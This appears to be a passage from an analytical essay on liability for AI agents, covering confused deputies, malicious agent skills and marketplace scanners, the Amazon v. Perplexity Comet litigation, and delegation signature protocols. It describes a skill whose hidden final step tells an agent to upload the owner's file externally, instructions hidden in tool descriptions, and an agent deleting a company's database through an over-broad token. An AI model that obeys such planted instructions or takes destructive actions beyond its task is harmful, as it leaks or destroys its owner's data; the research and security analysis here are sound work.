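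Necula and Lee tried this on packet filters, small programs that select network traffic. These run in the core of the operating system, where a bug can crash the whole machine. The host had to check each proof only once, which took one to three milliseconds, and the filters then ran faster than those that relied on other safety methods. The main difficulty at the time was producing the proofs. *Safe, Untrusted Agents Using Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula and Lee, 1998) later extended the idea to rules about which data an agent may use and how many resources it may consume.

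The guarantee covers only what the host put in its policy. Necula's main example is an agent that adds up a list of numbers. The policy controls which parts of memory the agent may read and write, but it allows any number as the result, so an agent that always returned the wrong total would still satisfy it. An airline that wanted to prevent unwanted bookings would have to define "unwanted" in formal logic.

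### Why there is no general test

No program that the host uses to check agents' code can correctly predict in every case whether an agent will misbehave.

No checker can correctly tell, for every program, whether it will delete the host's files. If one could, someone could write a program that runs the checker on its own code, deletes the files if the answer is "safe", and stops without deleting anything if the answer is "dangerous". Either answer would be wrong. Alan Turing used a similar argument in 1936 to show that no general method can tell whether a program will ever finish running.

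No test can admit every harmless program and keep out every harmful one. This limit matters less in practice, because most programs aren't trying to trick the checker and a host can refuse any program it can't prove safe. The host will then turn away some harmless programs, a problem that proof-carrying code reduces by requiring the program's maker to supply the proof. But because no test is perfect, one harmful agent getting through doesn't by itself show that the host was careless.

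### The confused deputy

A program that the host has every reason to trust can also damage it. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an example from Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare had a compiler, which translated customers' code into a form the machine could run. Customers could name a file for the compiler's debugging notes. The compiler also recorded statistics in a system directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write there. The same directory held the company's billing file.

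One customer told the compiler to write the debugging notes to the billing file. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write there, and the compiler overwrote the billing information.

Hardy called the compiler a *confused deputy*, a program that somebody induces to use its legitimate permissions on their behalf. The compiler had authority from both Tymshare and the customer, and no way to specify whose authority it was using. It would have passed all the usual checks, because Tymshare knew where it came from, nobody had tampered with it, and it wrote only where it had permission to write.

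Hardy asked, "Who is to blame?" The code had been correct when the programmers wrote it, and it became wrong when Tymshare gave the compiler the extra permission. Hardy's solution was *capabilities*, tokens that both identify a file and authorise the holder to use it. The compiler would have one capability for the statistics file, and the customer would have to supply another for the debugging notes. A customer with no capability for the billing file could not have the notes written there.

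The host usually decides which permissions its own programs get, which is a good reason to hold it responsible for confused deputies. Railway made a similar mistake by issuing broad access tokens, one of which let an agent delete PocketOS's database.

Some tools for AI agents have this problem too. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) scanned the code of 14,353 servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol and found 98 that appeared to use a caller's login token to make requests to another service. After checking a sample by hand, Kraishan estimated that about 0.5% of all the servers scanned really did this.

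### When the visitor is a page of instructions

A *skill* is a folder containing a file of plain-language instructions, and sometimes scripts, for doing a particular task. When an AI agent uses a skill, it loads the instructions and follows them with its own permissions. The agent's owner is therefore the skill's host, and usually relies on a marketplace to check the skill.

*Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a skill for summarising spreadsheets whose last step tells the agent to upload the file to an outside address for "validation". The skill needs no malicious code, because the agent already has the tools to read a file and send it. The agent becomes a confused deputy, using its legitimate access to leak the owner's data.

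Signatures and sandboxes still work on skills, but proof-carrying code has no real equivalent for them. A proof about code relies on a specification of exactly what each instruction does on a given processor. Nobody can specify a sentence's effect on a language model as exactly, because it also depends on the model, the owner's request and whatever else the model has read.

Attackers seem to rely more on a skill's instruction files than on its executable code. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 157 skills that they judged malicious and found 632 separate security problems. The instruction files contained 84% of these problems, and executable code contained fewer than 9%.

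### How many are harmful

Liu and colleagues found the 157 among 98,380 skills that they collected in January 2026 from two marketplaces, skills.rest and SkillsMP. A search for suspicious patterns reduced these to 4,287. The team ran each one in an isolated environment containing fake passwords to see whether it would steal them or make unexplained connections. Two of the researchers then examined the 762 skills that behaved suspiciously.

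Liu and colleagues identified 157 skills as malicious, or 0.16% of the collection. They regard this as a minimum because they ran each skill for at most 60 seconds at a time, and some attacks wait longer. But the count may also include mistakes. Yang and colleagues examined the same 157 skills and confirmed only 95 as malicious, or about one in 1,000 of the original collection. They judged 34 harmless and the rest risky or unclear.

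Studies that count vulnerabilities report much higher figures. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) examined 31,132 skills, and *SkillProbe* (2026) reports that 26.1% of them had at least one vulnerability. Serious vulnerabilities appeared in 5.2%. A vulnerable skill is one that somebody could misuse, even if its author meant no harm. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) argues for measuring the intent behind a skill separately from the skill's power, because a skill written in good faith may still have more access than is safe.

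Tool servers show a similar pattern. Kraishan found serious weaknesses in 11% of the scanned servers, or about 7.6% after correcting for the scanner's false alarms. Most were careless settings that let anyone on the network connect. Researchers have often demonstrated attacks that hide instructions in a server's tool descriptions. The scan found no obvious examples, but it could not have detected well-disguised ones.

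*Exposed by Design* (2026) tested 414 servers over the internet and found 68 vulnerabilities worth reporting. Nearly 92% of these servers did not use OAuth, a common standard for controlling access. That may be reasonable for a server that only reports the weather, but some offered tools that let a caller run commands without any access control.

### What the marketplaces' scanners catch

ClawHub, the marketplace for OpenClaw, checks skills more thoroughly than most marketplaces do. In early 2026, it was scanning skills after they were published, according to *SkillProbe*. By the end of May, it was checking them before listing them, according to *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026). It used a virus scanner, a search for dangerous code patterns and SkillSpector, an AI-based tool from Nvidia. An AI model then assessed the results and produced a verdict. ClawHub had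 proposed signing approved skills but had not started.

Koc and colleagues, who work for the OpenClaw Foundation and Nvidia, examined the results for 67,453 skills. The final verdict was "clean" for 61.9%, "suspicious" for 37.8% and "malicious" for 0.3%. The three scanners rarely agreed on which skills to flag. All three flagged only 0.69%, and most of the flagged skills had a warning from just one scanner. Of the 206 skills that ClawHub called malicious, the virus scanner had flagged 150 and SkillSpector had flagged 14. The scanners look for different things, so each may still be useful, but a marketplace that relied on only one would miss a lot.

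These figures don't show which verdicts were right. Yang and colleagues tested six scanners on 886 malicious skills and 591 harmless ones, some from real marketplaces and some made by researchers for testing. The table applies the results for four scanners to an imaginary marketplace with 100,000 skills, 100 of them malicious. Three of the four use an AI model, and the table gives the best overall result for each.

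| Scanner | Malicious skills blocked, out of 100 | Harmless skills blocked, out of 99,900 |
|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's own pattern search | 7 | 0 |
| AI-Infra-Guard, used by ClawHub | 86 | about 8,500 |
| skill-scanner, used by the marketplace SkillMD | 95 | about 17,800 |
| skill-vetter, not used by any marketplace in the study | 93 | about 6,300 |

Because malicious skills are so rare, even a fairly accurate scanner blocks far more harmless skills than malicious ones. Skill-scanner would block nearly 190 harmless skills for every malicious one. The real rate of false alarms may be somewhat lower, because other researchers had already mistaken some of the harmless skills in the test for malicious ones.

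Many false alarms happen because a scanner detects a sensitive action without working out what it is for. One scanner blocked a skill for making phone calls because it sent a password-like key to a calling service, but that service had issued the key, so this was an ordinary login. The opposite mistake is also common. In 151 of its 177 misses across three AI models, skill-vetter found the suspicious part of the skill and then dismissed it.

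Running skill-vetter with an inexpensive model cost about a tenth of a cent per skill, or roughly $116 for the imaginary marketplace. Yang and colleagues found that SkillsMP and skills.rest had no scanner, which is hard to defend at that price. Having people review the results would cost more. If each of the 6,300 harmless skills took ten minutes, the reviewers would need 1,050 hours. A marketplace could instead publish the warnings and let users decide, but SkillSpector advised against installing nearly 46% of the skills on ClawHub, and users are unlikely to take such frequent warnings seriously.

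### After the check

A marketplace can also remove a skill after somebody reports it. Liu and colleagues reported all 157 skills they had identified as malicious, and the marketplaces removed every one. They took the removals as confirmation of their findings. But if Yang and colleagues' later review is correct, 34 of those skills were harmless, so the removals may show only that marketplaces tend to trust researchers' reports.

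Removing a skill doesn't stop its author from publishing it again. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026), which describes 76 manually confirmed malicious listings on ClawHub, reports that attackers republish the same skill under new names and authors. A marketplace can block exact copies fairly easily, but an attacker can reword a page of instructions in seconds.

Tools can also change after a host has approved them. Kraishan compared successive versions of 8,900 tool servers in the protocol's public registry. About 41% had changed their description or destination without changing their name or other identifiers, at least half of them on the day they were first published. Kraishan also found that 370 servers had moved to a different internet host, and thinks most of these moves were routine. But a routine move and a takeover look the same in the registry, which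 also doesn't record changes to the tools themselves.

A host can protect itself from some of this by accepting only the exact version it checked, and by asking the owner again if the server moves. This works for a skill, which the host can copy and keep, but less well for a tool that runs on an outsider's machine, because the outsider can replace the program without changing its address. Some of these outsiders may also be hard to find later. *Exposed by Design* confirmed 640 working servers in July 2026, and 41.6% of them disappeared within three days.

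### What a careful host can prevent

Hosts can prevent most damage to things that a visiting agent never needed to touch. The consultant's client could have given the inspection agent read-only access, and if the client let the agent change live files without a good reason, the client should bear part of the loss. A host should also bear part of the loss if its own program has broad permissions that a stranger can use.

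A host can limit, but not prevent, the harm that a visiting agent does with permissions it needs for its job. An airline can't tell which bookings a customer wanted, but it can refuse to sell an agent more than nine seats at a time, so a corrupted agent takes nine seats instead of 100. It would be harsh to make the airline's rivals or customers bear a loss of 100 seats when such a simple limit was available. It would be equally harsh to blame the airline for a loss of nine seats if it had set the limit.

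Marketplaces' responsibility is harder to judge because researchers have mostly tested their scanners separately, not the whole process, including human review. Independent testers could measure how well the whole process works by submitting harmless imitations of malicious skills, with the marketplace's consent but without the reviewers' knowledge, and altering some of them after approval. They would need to record how many skills got through, how long each stayed up and how many agents installed it. If a marketplace stopped 95 out of 100 and removed the others within a day, it would be hard to call it careless when a real malicious skill got through. If 40 were still up a month later, a user who lost data to a malicious skill would have a good argument that the marketplace should pay.

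## Whose permission counts, the owner's or the host's?

A host may also want to keep out an agent that works as its owner intended. A shop may dislike another company's software choosing what its customers see, and a university may want to keep its computers free for its own researchers. The agent's owner can reply that they are entitled to use the service and have chosen to do so through a program.

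The answer affects who pays when something goes wrong. Suppose a traveller's agent, running on a booking company's server, has just paid $600 for a non-refundable flight. The company shuts the agent down before it can book the connecting flight, and the traveller has to abandon the trip. The traveller bears the loss if the company was allowed to stop the agent whenever it liked, but may have a claim if the company needed a good reason. An owner who sends an agent to a host that has forbidden it will also find it harder to argue that they took reasonable care if the agent does damage there.

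### Stopping an agent that is already running

*Are mobile agents outlawed processes?* (Brazier, Oskamp and colleagues, 2003) examines whether a host may slow, alter or kill a running agent without its owner's consent. It covers cases under Dutch law where the owner and host have no contract, because a contract would normally settle the question.

The Convention on Cybercrime, an international treaty, requires countries to make it a crime to delete or alter computer data intentionally and "without right". A running program isn't quite the same as data, but stopping one usually destroys some data, such as the fares an agent has collected so far. Whether the host commits an offence therefore depends on whether it has a right to stop the agent. The host owns the machine, which counts in its favour, but it also let the agent start, and the owner may have relied on the agent being able to finish.

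A Dutch appeal ruling, later overturned, suggested that owning a machine might not be enough to keep others from using it. The internet provider XS4ALL wanted to stop the company Ab.Fab from sending advertising e-mail to its subscribers, and argued that the computers and transmission capacity were its property. In July 2002 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected this argument. It held that XS4ALL had to accept some limits on its rights as an owner, because it offered a service through which the public could write to its subscribers and because e-mail was becoming important to society. The Dutch Supreme Court overturned the ruling in 2004, so the case now gives agents' owners much less support than it did when Brazier and colleagues wrote.

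They also used an American case, *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), to identify what might matter. Bidder's Edge let people search many auction sites at once, and its software robots repeatedly searched eBay to keep its database up to date. A federal court in California found that this was *trespass to chattels*, which means interfering with someone's movable property and causing harm. Anyone could visit eBay's site, but eBay told robots to stay out and had asked Bidder's Edge to stop. eBay didn't have to show that the robots had crowded out its customers, only that they used capacity it could have used for something else.

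Brazier and colleagues concluded that four circumstances matter. Each can favour either side.

| Circumstance | In the host's favour | In the owner's favour |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions of use | The host stated clear conditions, and the agent broke them | The host stated none, so the owner expected the agent to be able to finish |
| The host's interest | The agent damages the system or uses capacity that others need | The agent costs the host almost nothing |
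| The measure taken | The host used the mildest measure that would work | The host killed an agent that it could have slowed down |
| The kind of service | A private system | A public service that people depend on, such as e-mail |

A host has many options short of killing an agent. It can give the agent less processor time, limit how often it sends messages, or move it into a sandbox. It can also make the agent move to another host, or send it home with its latest state intact. Under Dutch law, the host's response should be proportionate and the least drastic one that works. If an agent sends thousands of messages a minute, the host should probably try limiting its messages before deleting it. The booking company could have sent the traveller's agent home with its flight confirmation, so that the agent could book the connection somewhere else.

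Brazier and colleagues also wanted hosts to state their conditions in a form that agents could understand and acknowledge. Technical barriers are a poor way to state conditions. When eBay blocked the internet addresses that Bidder's Edge was using, it stopped permitted searches along with forbidden ones. Bidder's Edge then hid its address by going through other computers, and it could have argued that eBay allowed that route because eBay had not blocked it.

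### Facebook's refusal and its users' consent

A host can detect an agent that runs on its machine, but it can mistake an agent that works through a customer's account for the customer. Hosts that can't reliably block agents of this second kind have gone to court instead.

Power Ventures ran a website that showed people their contacts from several social networks on one page. It ran a promotion that rewarded users for inviting others, and it caused messages to go to those users' friends within Facebook. Facebook sent Power a letter telling it to stop, but Power continued. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit held Power liable under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for what it did after receiving the letter.

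Power's users had agreed to the messages, and until the letter arrived Power could reasonably have thought their consent was enough. After that, it also needed Facebook's permission. The court compared Power to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe-deposit box and brings a shotgun to the bank. The friend can let that person open the box, but the bank can still refuse to let them in. On this reasoning, the host's refusal overrides the user's permission, at least when the refusal is clear.

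### How Comet shops on Amazon

Perplexity's Comet works much like any other web browser until the user turns on its Assistant, which sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and gets instructions back. If the user asks for a kettle from Amazon, only the user's computer communicates with Amazon, and the browser requests each page in the ordinary way.

A browser normally sends a website a short piece of text, called a *user-agent string*, that identifies the browser. Perplexity chose not to disclose in this text that an AI agent was at work. Doing so would have allowed Amazon to block the Assistant. Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive before Comet's release that Perplexity's agents could not use its store, and repeated this afterwards. The companies disagree about whether Perplexity deliberately altered the text after Amazon blocked the Assistant. According to the law firm Ballard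 Spahr (2026), Amazon also complained that the Assistant sent customers' private account information to Perplexity's servers.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney, who had indicated at the hearing that the case was close, granted an injunction. She found strong evidence that Perplexity entered customers' accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". Like the court in *Power Ventures*, she considered the customer's permission insufficient. The Act also requires at least $5,000 of losses in a year, and Amazon pointed to the hours its staff had spent on tools to detect and block Comet. The injunction never took effect because the Ninth Circuit paused it, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

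### The user did it

The Ninth Circuit treated the Assistant as a tool when it vacated the injunction on 4 August. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, Judge Milan Smith (2026) wrote that the Act punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, so the court had to decide which person had used the tool to enter Amazon's computers.

The Supreme Court had already defined access as entering a computer system or part of one. The judges did not think that receiving screenshots and sending instructions amounted to entering Amazon's servers, so in their view it was the user who had entered them. They distinguished *Power Ventures* because the court in that case had assumed without discussion that Power accessed Facebook.

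The judges were also cautious because the Act is mainly a criminal law, and courts interpret ambiguous criminal laws in the defendant's favour. Under Amazon's theory, people who shopped with Comet might have been guilty of helping Perplexity break into Amazon's computers, and the judges doubted that Congress had wanted to make them criminals.

Because the court decided that Perplexity did not access Amazon, it didn't have to decide the main question, whether Perplexity needed Amazon's permission as well as the customer's. *Power Ventures* still stands, so a company that enters a website's computers itself can't rely on the users' consent after the website has told it to stop.

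The court's treatment of California's hacking law is less convincing. That law also covers anyone who *causes* a computer to be accessed, and Perplexity's servers choose the pages that the user's computer requests. Smith accepted that California's definition of access might be broader than the federal one, but said only that the law still concerns whoever accesses the computer or causes the access, and that this was the user. Because Perplexity selects each page, it seems to have at least some part in causing the visit.

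Amazon's evidence of harm was weak. It argued that the Assistant might not choose the best price or delivery option, which could make customers think less of Amazon. The judges found this speculative, partly because the customers had chosen to use the Assistant. Amazon also argued that Comet created security risks, but according to Perplexity, Amazon's own expert could not fully reproduce them. Only one of the expert's examples involved a shopping site, and that site was not Amazon.

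The ruling doesn't settle liability in tort, or whether a maker might control an agent so closely that the maker itself enters the website. According to a footnote, Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) points out that agents with more autonomy, or with a more direct connection to the website, might still break the hacking laws. The decision was only a prediction of who would win at trial.

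Whether an agent's maker connects directly to the shop could matter a great deal. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent visits websites from a computer that OpenAI hosts, so OpenAI's own machines communicate with the shop. If two people gave the same errand to two agents, one running in its maker's data centre and the other on the customer's laptop, only the first agent's maker might be breaking the law. This distinction may be reasonable for a law against breaking into computers, but it has little to do with whether the shop should be able to refuse the agent.

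### Amazon turns to contract law

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, and called Comet "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court refused on 10 September, MediaPost reported.

Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint. Constantin (2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*) reports that the complaint relies more on contract law than on hacking law, and that it accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. The accusation could matter because the August ruling depended on the judges' understanding of how Perplexity's servers worked, and they had expressly left open what they would decide on different facts.

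Amazon had also just started to block Muse, an AI assistant from Meta that can shop for its users. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Amazon had first asked Meta to remove Amazon's store from Muse, and Meta declined. Muse's users then saw a message that "access by an unauthorized AI agent" violated the terms they had agreed to as Amazon customers. Amazon complained that Muse didn't identify itself and appeared to capture and store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that Muse could use passwords without seeing them. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI too.

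### What a veto does to investment

Zhang and Xu use an economic model to compare three rules for whose permission counts. Under *platform control*, the host may refuse any agent. Under *user control*, the account holder may use any agent. Under *certified delegation*, the host must admit an agent that meets a published safety standard but may refuse the rest.

The model has a user, an agent's maker, and a platform that acts as the host. Before they bargain over how to share the benefits, each invests in something that is useful mainly in this relationship. The user sets up tasks and preferences, the maker adapts the agent to the platform, and the platform builds its security and infrastructure. They can't write a contract in advance that covers everything, because agents and websites keep changing.

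The main problem with platform control is *hold-up*. Suppose a maker spends $60 adapting its agent to a shop, and the result would be worth $100. Once the maker has spent the money, the shop can demand half the value and threaten to block the agent if refused. The maker would receive $50 and lose $10, so it doesn't build the agent, and nobody gets the $40 net benefit. Now suppose the shop can't block the agent, and the user and maker could get $60 of value without its cooperation. They would bargain with the shop only over the other $40. If the shop takes half of that, the user and maker keep $80 together, which covers the $60 cost, so the project can go ahead.

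User control creates a safety problem. An agent can overload a website, leak other people's information or make fraud harder to detect, and the maker bears only part of the harm. In the model, bargaining leaves the maker with a third of it. A $10 safeguard that would prevent $24 of harm would therefore save the maker only $8, so the maker leaves it out. Certification is meant to address both this problem and exclusion by hosts. A maker that meets the standard knows the host can't shut it out, but the host can still refuse a maker that skimps on safety.

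Zhang and Xu simulated the three rules with parameter values they chose themselves. They say the results are illustrations, not estimates for any real company or dispute. The table gives their results in the model's units.

| Rule | Maker's investment | Total benefit after costs | Shortfall from the best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible outcome | 1.89 | 10.90 | none |
| Platform control | 1.01 | 8.78 | 19.5% |
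| User control | 1.08 | 8.99 | 17.5% |
| Certified delegation | 1.96 | 9.86 | 9.5% |

In the model, letting the user decide instead of the host makes little difference. Most of the improvement comes from the safety standard, which makes the maker invest almost twice as much. But the model uses a single number for the maker's spending on both safety and usefulness, so a stricter safety standard automatically produces a more useful agent. A real maker might pay for audit logs by cutting its other spending.

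The model also largely leaves out the harm that a host's veto could prevent. In the model, risk depends only on how much the maker invests, so even a host that is good at spotting dangerous agents can't reduce it by refusing them. This makes platform control look worse than it might be in practice.

The published figures aren't entirely consistent either. At a maker's investment of 1.96, the results list a risk cost of 0.020, while the paper's formula gives about 0.031. Recalculating the total benefits from the printed formulas changes them slightly but doesn't change the ranking of the three rules.

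The certification standard also has to be set at the right level. Certification beat both alternatives over only about 17% of the range of standards that Zhang and Xu tried. A standard that is too lax prevents little harm, and makers won't meet one that is too strict. Even at the best level, makers might need a subsidy or other incentive to comply. Certification came out ahead in 13 of 14 variations of the model.

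The best rule also depends on the service. Zhang and Xu ran one version loosely based on Amazon and Perplexity, and another based on a dispute between the Chinese messaging service WeChat and the AI assistant Doubao. User control did better than platform control in the shopping version, but the two were nearly equal in the messaging version. A shopping agent mostly handles its owner's business, while an agent in a messaging account also reads messages from other people, who never agreed to share them with a program.

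### The best case for each side

The owner's best argument is that the agent does only what the owner could do by hand. A customer may search for kettles, compare them and buy one, and the shop gets the same order and payment if a program does this for the customer. Perplexity argues that an agent inherits its user's permissions, according to Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall*. If a shop could forbid the agent, it could decide which software its customers use on their own computers.

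The shop may also have selfish reasons for refusing an agent. In *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*, Atkins (2026) reports Perplexity's claim that Amazon wants to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with advertisements. Amazon does have a buying agent, Buy for Me, which has grown from 65,000 products at launch to more than half a million, some from outside Amazon's store. That doesn't prove Perplexity's claim, but it is a good reason not to assume that every refusal is a security measure.

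The host's best argument is that its permission was always limited. Amazon let people open accounts on certain terms, and it pays for the servers and deals with the fraud. It can't inspect Comet's design or see what Perplexity does with the screenshots. If a malicious web page redirects an agent that is logged in to a customer's account, the customer will probably complain to Amazon about the purchases. If a host had to wait for proof of damage before refusing an agent, the first few hundred customers might lose money before it could act.

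Amazon compares agents to food delivery apps, which should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison supports a duty for agents to disclose what they are, but it is a weaker argument for a right to refuse them. A delivery company carries the food from the restaurant to the diner and can let it get cold. Comet's user buys directly from Amazon, through an account that Amazon gave them.

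Of the four circumstances that Brazier and colleagues identified, the first would help Amazon's case, because Amazon stated its conditions clearly and repeatedly. The other three would help it less, because Amazon has shown little damage so far, a complete ban is the most drastic measure available, and millions of people rely on its store, though not in the way they rely on e-mail. Amazon could more easily justify requiring agents to identify themselves, limiting how many pages they load and asking customers to confirm each purchase.

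But agents won't identify themselves if the host will then block them. Perplexity had this reason not to identify its agent, and Amazon's treatment of Muse suggests the concern was realistic. So a duty to identify agents needs to come with some limit on when hosts can refuse them. Zhang and Xu would require hosts to give evidence of a risk and let certified agents appeal, with emergency suspensions for serious threats. Where the host competes with the agent's maker, they prefer independent certifiers, because the host could set a standard that only its own agent met. These requirements seem right for a shop of Amazon's size, but they would be a heavy burden for a shop with two employees, whose customers can easily go elsewhere.

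### What a ruling on contract or tort would settle

A contract ruling would come closest to settling whose permission counts. If a court enforced Amazon's ban on unauthorised agents, a customer's right to use an account would not include a right to send an agent into it. Unlike the hacking ruling, this result wouldn't depend on whether the agent ran on a laptop or in a data centre.

The ruling might still not apply to Perplexity, the agent's maker. Customers agreed to Amazon's terms, but they bind Perplexity only if it agreed too. Otherwise Amazon would need another argument, such as that Perplexity knowingly induced its customers to break their agreements. Amazon could instead close a customer's account or sue the customer. Suing would make little sense, because a customer whose agent bought a $30 kettle has probably cost Amazon nothing.

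In a comment beneath McCarthy's account of the August ruling, Eric Goldman warns that enforcing such terms could also expose ordinary people to serious legal risk unless they checked that they had permission to visit every service they used. But he also asks why the law shouldn't support a refusal as clear as Amazon's. He expects no easy answer, because website operators need some power to exclude attackers but tend to claim more than they need.

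A tort ruling would matter most to hosts that have no contract with the person who sends the agent. *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* would help them, but the California Supreme Court narrowed this kind of claim in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), which held that electronic contact with a computer is a trespass only if it damages the computer or interferes with how it works. A shopping agent that loads 20 pages to find a kettle is unlikely to do either. If courts apply this rule to AI agents, a host will be able to sue for trespass when an agent overloads its system, but not just because it doesn't want the agent there.

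A tort case could also settle how much a maker can do before the law treats it as the one acting. Goldman cites *Ticketmaster v. RMG*, a 2007 case about software that ticket brokers used to buy scarce concert tickets. As he understands the facts, RMG supplied the software and routed the brokers' requests through its own internet addresses, which made them harder to block. Ticketmaster won against RMG on several legal theories. If a court held that Perplexity acts on Amazon's site because its servers choose each step, that reasoning would make it easier to hold makers responsible when their agents do damage. Victims would have to show that the maker had supplied a defective or carelessly designed tool if the court held instead that only the user acts.

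Neither kind of ruling would necessarily give customers a right to bring their agents. The Ninth Circuit lifted an order against Perplexity but didn't order Amazon to serve Comet's users. Seven weeks later, Amazon blocked Muse without asking a court. A duty to admit agents, like the one Zhang and Xu propose, would probably have to come from new legislation or competition law.

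## Can anyone prove afterwards who performed an action?

Amazon's records are of limited help in its dispute with Perplexity, because a request from Perplexity's Comet browser looks much like one from a customer using an ordinary browser. Any rule about who should pay is hard to apply when the acts of an owner, an agent and a host look alike in the records.

An agent's owner can claim that somebody else sent it. Its maker can claim that the owner typed the harmful command and blamed the software. A host accused of tampering can reply that the agent arrived in that state, and the host usually keeps the log needed to disprove this. A court that divided liability according to each party's control would still need to know how each party used it. When an agent deleted PocketOS's database, Railway received a request with a valid PocketOS token. Without the record of the agent's session, Railway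 would have had little way to tell that request from an employee's.

### Speaking for someone else

Computer scientists had a theory of delegation before mobile agents became popular. Butler Lampson, Martín Abadi and colleagues set it out in *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (1992). Its central relation is "speaks for". If A speaks for B, others may treat any statement A makes as B's.

A cryptographic key can link an order to the key's owner. Suppose Alice keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Only the private key can produce her signature, but anyone can check the signature with the public key. If a server receives a signed order to delete a file and the signature passes the check, the server can treat the order as Alice's.

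The relation also works in chains. If Alice signs a statement that a certain workstation speaks for her, the server can treat the workstation's requests as hers. But then nothing distinguishes Alice from the workstation, so the theory has a weaker form in which a request comes from "the workstation for Alice". The server can give this pair fewer rights than Alice has, such as permission to read a file but not delete it, and can record both names.

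Recording both names is useful only if neither party can sign as the other. Crispo and Christianson, in *A Note About the Semantics of Delegation*, argue that most existing schemes, including those of Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, failed to ensure this. These schemes provide what they call *delegation of rights*, in which the owner lends an agent some permissions but also keeps them, and can use them while pretending to be the agent.

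The older schemes guarded against outsiders and trusted the owner. That was reasonable when a manager delegated work to a secretary, since they belonged to the same organisation and the manager could often undo a mistake. But people also delegate jobs they don't know how to do, often to a stranger with a good reputation. Crispo and Christianson expected software agents to do many such jobs, for owners who don't know how the agent works or which sites it will visit.

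### A free flight

In one example, a company pays an annual subscription to a service that finds and books cheap flights. The service promises to pay the company back if it finds the same flight at a lower fare.

Under delegation of rights, the company makes a new pair of keys for the job and signs a *delegation token* containing its name, the new public key, the rights it is lending and the period for which they are valid. It sends the token and the private key to the flight-finder over a secure channel. To book a seat, the flight-finder signs the request with the private key and attaches the token. The airline checks the company's signature on the token, then uses the public key in the token to check the request.

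The secure channel keeps the private key from outsiders, but the company made the key and still has a copy. Suppose the same flight is on sale for $300 and $450, and the guarantee refunds the whole fare. The company could use its copy to book the $450 seat, show the flight-finder the $300 offer, and claim the refund. It would fly for free, and the airline's record would be the same as if the flight-finder had carelessly booked the more expensive seat.

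Honest customers are also at risk. If the flight-finder did book the more expensive seat, it can accuse the company of forging the request, and the company can't disprove this.

### Letting the agent choose the key

Crispo and Christianson propose *delegation of responsibility*, in which it is always possible to tell the owner's acts from the agent's. Their protocol has three messages:

1. The company tells the flight-finder which task it wants to delegate, and asks which key the flight-finder will use.
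2. The flight-finder chooses a pair of keys, keeps the private one, and sends back the public one.
3. The company signs a token containing both parties' names, that public key, the task and the validity period.

The flight-finder then books as before. The company can't forge a booking, because it never had the private key, and the flight-finder can't forge the token, because it doesn't have the company's key. If the airline has a $450 booking with the flight-finder's signature, the flight-finder owes the refund.

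They use "responsible" narrowly, to mean the party that an unbiased observer reading the audit files would think most likely to have carried out the action. They leave legal responsibility to other evidence, such as paper documents. The signature would settle the argument over the refund, but the company might still have to pay the airline because it authorised the flight-finder to book.

The protocol is only an outline and leaves out how the parties prove who they are. A dishonest company could therefore make both keys itself and sign a token falsely stating that the flight-finder had chosen them. To prevent this, the flight-finder has to sign its reply with a long-term key that others already know is its own, and an arbitrator has to ask to see the reply. Crispo and Christianson also set aside replay attacks, such as an airline processing the same signed booking twice to charge for two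 seats. Giving each request a unique number would prevent these.

### What a valid signature leaves open

A signature proves that somebody used a key, but not who. If a malicious host copies the key from an agent running on its machine, the host's signatures will look the same as the agent's. For AI agents, who controls the computer that stores the key can therefore matter more than who generated it. The flight-finder kept its key on its own system. If an agent runs on its owner's laptop, the owner may be able to copy the key and repeat the refund fraud, and if it runs on the maker's servers, the maker can sign as the agent.

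A valid signature also doesn't show whether somebody deceived the agent. If a web page persuades a shopping agent to buy the wrong kettle, the agent still signs the order with the right key. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards for identifying agents, notes that none of the credentials it examines can show whether an agent's reasoning is genuine or manipulated.

Many harmful acts never involve a signed request. The consultant's inspection agent ran on the client's server, where deleting a file took only an ordinary instruction to the operating system. A delegation token could prove that the consultant had sent the agent, but the only record of what it did might be a log that the client controlled.

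### Who holds the key in newer schemes

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) builds on two widely used standards, OAuth and OpenID Connect. OAuth lets a person give one service limited access to another, such as letting a calendar read bookings from an airline's site. OpenID Connect lets a login provider confirm who the person is.

The scheme uses three tokens. One identifies the user and another describes the agent. The user signs the third, a delegation token that refers to the other two and can list the agent's task and limits. A shop that receives the tokens can check that it is dealing with an AI agent, whose agent it is, and what the user has permitted. Comet's requests to Amazon included none of this information.

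But the scheme doesn't solve the flight-finder's problem. The agent's owner "controls all keying material", so an owner could sign a request and blame the agent. The shop may not care who signed, since it can hold the customer to the purchase either way. But who signed matters a lot to the agent's maker if the customer asks the maker for a refund.

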